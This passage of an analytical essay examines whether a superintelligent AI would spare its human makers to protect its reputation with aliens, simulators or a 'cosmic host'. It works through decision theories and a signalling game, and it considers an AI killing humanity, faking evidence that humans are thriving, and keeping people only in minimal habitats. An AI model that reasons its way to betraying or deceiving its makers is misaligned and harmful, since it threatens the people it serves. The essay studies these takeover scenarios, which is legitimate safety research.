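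Miller and three co-authors (2023) wrote a similar letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended. In Chakrabarti's version, treating humans well may signal trustworthiness to aliens, and respecting human property may reassure future trading partners that the AI would respect theirs. The letter also warns the AI that, without asking the aliens, it can't know how they would interpret the extermination of humans.

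Anyone who writes such a letter has an obvious interest in its conclusion. A reader of *Message to Any Future AI* pointed out that Turchin would argue against exterminating humans whether or not the arguments were true, so an AI would have reason to discount them. Turchin replied that he was addressing a young AI, not yet superintelligent, and that it was fine if the AI worked out the same arguments for itself. His reply is reasonable, but it means a letter would add little to what a superintelligence could work out on its own.

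### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a much grander observer, the "cosmic host", which is whatever entity or group has preferences that dominate the universe at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite and we may be living in a simulation. Its members might share norms, and a newcomer would have moral and self-interested reasons to follow them.

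The host could influence a new AI in a place it can't reach. Suppose the AI cares about what happens in a region that the host controls. The host can predict how the AI will behave and treat that region accordingly. If the AI expects this, it has a reason to behave as the host wishes.

Bostrom's draft is mainly about what humans should do when they design a superintelligence, and he doesn't argue in it that the host would judge an AI by how it treated its makers. He comes closest to discussing reputation when he suggests that a cooperative superintelligence could be a valuable trading partner for the host and that a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome. But an AI might cooperate with its peers even if it had killed everyone on its home planet.

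The host might even prefer an AI that its makers had failed to control. Bostrom considers the possibility that such failures usually produce AIs with the same goal. If most of the host's members arose this way, they might welcome another AI that shared their goal. They would also have little standing to condemn it for betraying its makers if they had betrayed their own, just as governments with colonies of their own had little interest in punishing the removal of the Cherokees.

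*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) questions whether any such norms would form. Messages between stars take so long that two civilisations might get only one meaningful exchange. Some civilisations might not care what happens elsewhere, some might hide for fear of attack, and some might sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. None of these civilisations would be likely to shun an AI for what it had done on Earth.

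If observers deal with an AI only once, they have no later exchange in which to punish it for cheating. But this makes it more important for them to judge its character beforehand, and its treatment of its makers may be some of the only evidence available.

### How the AI's decision theory matters

Whether anyone has to find out about the betrayal depends partly on the AI's decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions.

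An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the act it expects to have the best effects. It spares humans only if this could cause something it wants, such as a better reception from aliens who learn of it. This is the ordinary reputation argument, and the agent compares expected loss and gain as before. Civilisations too far away ever to learn what happened on Earth don't affect its choice.

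An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If the universe is large enough, other agents probably make decisions in much the same way, so the agent's own cooperation is evidence that they cooperate too. *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains that this gives an agent reason to cooperate only in proportion to how similar the others are. Minds with very different origins might not be similar enough. The evidence could also favour betrayal. If the AI believes that ruthless agents tend to survive, learning that it had killed humans might be good news about its own prospects.

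An agent that follows *functional decision theory* chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Turchin illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he expects the man to pay him once they reach town. In town, the man gains nothing by paying, so a causal decision theorist wouldn't pay. A functional decision theorist would, because a driver who could predict a refusal would have left him in the desert.

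Turchin compares the AI to the hitchhiker in the Parfit's hitchhiker problem and humans to the driver. But humans can't tell which AIs would repay them, so even functional decision theory gives the AI little reason to repay humans for building it.

An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't care whether some alien species survives, so it has little reason to spare its makers just to get similar AIs elsewhere to spare theirs. It wants the other AIs to cooperate with it. A policy of cooperating with other advanced AIs and doing as it likes with its makers would serve it better than a policy of sparing everyone. It would do better to spare its makers too if some of the other AIs cared about them and offered something in return.

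An AI might also include humans if it expected to be in their position one day. Chakrabarti argues that an AI can't fully control agents it sends to distant stars, because its instructions travel no faster than light. These agents might develop different goals and become a threat. By sparing humans, the AI would help establish a norm against killing one's creators.

This version has an advantage over the one about aliens, since the AI knows that these observers will exist and could easily learn its history. But an AI might be able to build agents whose goals don't drift. If it couldn't, agents that wanted to kill it would be unlikely to spare it just because it had once spared someone else, unless they feared their own creations in turn. The argument resembles Assadi's about AIs that expect to become obsolete, and it has the same weakness if the line of successors eventually ends.

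### A signal that a ruthless AI can also afford

The argument relies on an AI losing little by sparing humans. But if a ruthless AI would also lose little by sparing them, an observer learns little about the AI from finding humans alive.

Suppose an observer meets an AI that is either honest or ruthless. An honest AI would deal fairly and would never have killed its makers. A ruthless AI would cheat the observer, and kills its makers if it gains by doing so. They play one round of the optional cap game, in which declining gives each side 2. If the observer agrees to play, an honest AI gains 1 and a ruthless AI gains 3, because it gets 5 by cheating. The AI gives up 0.001 by sparing humans, and it thinks it has a 1% chance of ever meeting an observer. If sparing humans would certainly earn the observer's trust, a ruthless AI gains 0.03 on average by sparing them, thirty times what it gives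 up.

If the observer thinks that 80% of AIs are honest, both honest and ruthless AIs spare humans. The observer learns nothing from seeing the humans alive, so its estimate stays at 80%, above the two thirds it requires, and it plays. If it had found the humans dead, it would have known that the AI was ruthless and refused to play, which is why the ruthless AI spares them.

Now suppose the observer thinks that only 50% of AIs are honest. If every ruthless AI spared humans, the observer would still put the chance of honesty at 50% and decline, so a ruthless AI would gain nothing by sparing them. But if no ruthless AI spared humans, finding them alive would prove that an AI was honest, and every ruthless AI would then want to spare them. In equilibrium, a ruthless AI spares humans half the time. An observer that finds humans alive then raises its estimate to exactly two thirds and plays one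 time in thirty, which just makes up for what a ruthless AI loses by sparing them.

| AIs the observer expects to be honest | Ruthless AIs that spare humans | Estimated chance of honesty if humans are alive |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 100% | 80% |
| **50%** | 50% | 67% |
| **20%** | 12.5% | 67% |
| **5%** | 2.6% | 67% |

Humans are therefore safest if observers expect most AIs to be honest. If honest AIs are rare, observers distrust even an AI whose makers are alive, so most ruthless AIs don't spare their makers. If sparing humans took fewer resources, ruthless AIs still wouldn't do it more often, because observers would cooperate with AIs less often.

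An AI could try to prove its honesty by being far more generous than necessary. Suppose the AI is certain to meet the observer and they can play up to ten rounds. An honest AI gains 10 in total. A ruthless AI gains 3 by cheating in the first round, and the observer then refuses to play again. Giving up 5 to benefit humans would therefore be worthwhile for the honest AI but not for the ruthless one.

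But a more patient ruthless AI could cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, if it knew which round was last. It would gain 12, so the gift would be worthwhile for it too. A large gift is therefore better evidence of patience than of honesty. This evidence is still useful to the observer, because a patient partner behaves well for a long time. Humans' protection is much less certain, though, since the AI now has to make a real sacrifice for them.

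### How could a distant observer find out?

An AI can't overtake light that has already left Earth. From 100 light years away, a telescope array about 50,000 kilometres wide could in principle make out features 10 kilometres across. Aliens with one might see cities go dark and machines spread across the planet. Chakrabarti suggests they might also have picked up human radio signals, or be watching Earth from nearby.

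The images alone wouldn't show who was to blame, or even whether people had died or had voluntarily left their bodies behind. Observers might have to rely on the AI's own records, which it could have altered. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that civilisations might meet only at the edges of their territories, where neither could easily check what the other had done deep inside its territory. By then Earth could be millions of light years behind the border.

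An AI that had killed everyone might fake evidence that humans were thriving. If that were easy, observers would ignore such evidence, and an AI would have no reason to produce the genuine kind. An honest AI could invite visitors to inspect Earth and talk to anyone they liked. To deceive them, a dishonest AI would need people who could answer any question, and it might have to create living humans.

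Turchin mentions that an AI could store human DNA and records for billions of years and bring humans back if it ever needed them. This would take fewer resources than keeping billions of people alive in the meantime, and it weakens the argument that killing humans is irreversible. Chakrabarti replies that aliens might be able to tell a re-created population from the original, and that the re-created humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. But the AI might decide that having Earth to itself for millions of years was worth these drawbacks.

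Simulators would have none of these difficulties, because they could see everything. Turchin points out that they could also mislead the AI about its own age and abilities, so that even an AI that seemed to control a galaxy couldn't be sure the test was over. This would remove the predictable last round that usually undermines the threat of punishment.

Nobody knows whether simulators would be testing anything, or what they would be testing for. Bostrom mentions that a simulation might be set to run only until someone builds superintelligence. In that case, the AI would have nothing to lose by killing humans, since its world would be about to end anyway.

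### Ruthless, indifferent and suspicious observers

Some aliens or simulators might prefer ruthless AIs. If the AI thought they were as likely to reward killing humans as to punish it, and by as much, the two possibilities would cancel out. Turchin answers that killing and sparing humans are not symmetrical, because an AI that has spared humans can still kill them if it later learns that it should. This argument shows only that the AI should wait, but if it never learns what distant observers want, it may keep waiting, and humans would survive in the meantime.

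Observers might also have no interest in humans. Governments sometimes object to how other countries treat whales or cattle, but they rarely stop trading over it. Aliens might give an AI's makers even less thought. The usual reply is that only some of them need to care. Some alien AIs might have kept the values of the biological species that built them, and might punish an AI for killing its own makers. Since sparing humans would take so few resources, even a small chance of meeting such an alien AI could be enough reason to spare them.

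Observers that care nothing for humans may still learn from the betrayal if they are unsure of their own strength. When two civilisations first meet, one might be millions of years ahead, and neither can easily tell which. In the earlier example, a strong observer that knew of a robbery of the weak would decline to deal if it saw more than a 3% chance of ending up weak itself. Strangers meeting in space could easily put that chance higher. Aliens are therefore more likely than well-acquainted AIs on the same planet to take the fate of humans as a warning, provided they find out about it.

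Aliens might prefer to inspect the AI's mind, but if neither side knew which was more capable, both would have good reason to fear that an inspection would miss hidden flaws or expose secrets. The AI could point to living humans as evidence of its conduct without exposing itself. That evidence is a poor substitute for a reliable inspection, though, since a ruthless AI might have spared humans just to make a good impression.

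### Survival without a good life

An AI could keep humans alive in conditions that most of them would hate. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that such appeals might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because they don't ensure that people would have lives worth living. Turchin replies that an AI hoping to trade humans to aliens or simulators would ruin the trade by torturing them. He also sets out a minimum standard that includes preventing death and unbearable suffering, and leaving people free to do as they like within those limits.

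An AI would have a reason to meet this standard only if its observers cared about it and could check. If they wanted only proof that its makers had survived, a few thousand people in a closed habitat might be enough. A millionth of a galaxy's resources, by contrast, would give humans the energy of about 100,000 stars. A superintelligence that controlled a galaxy could provide either with a small fraction of its resources, but it would have no reputational reason to give humans the larger share if the habitat satisfied everyone watching.
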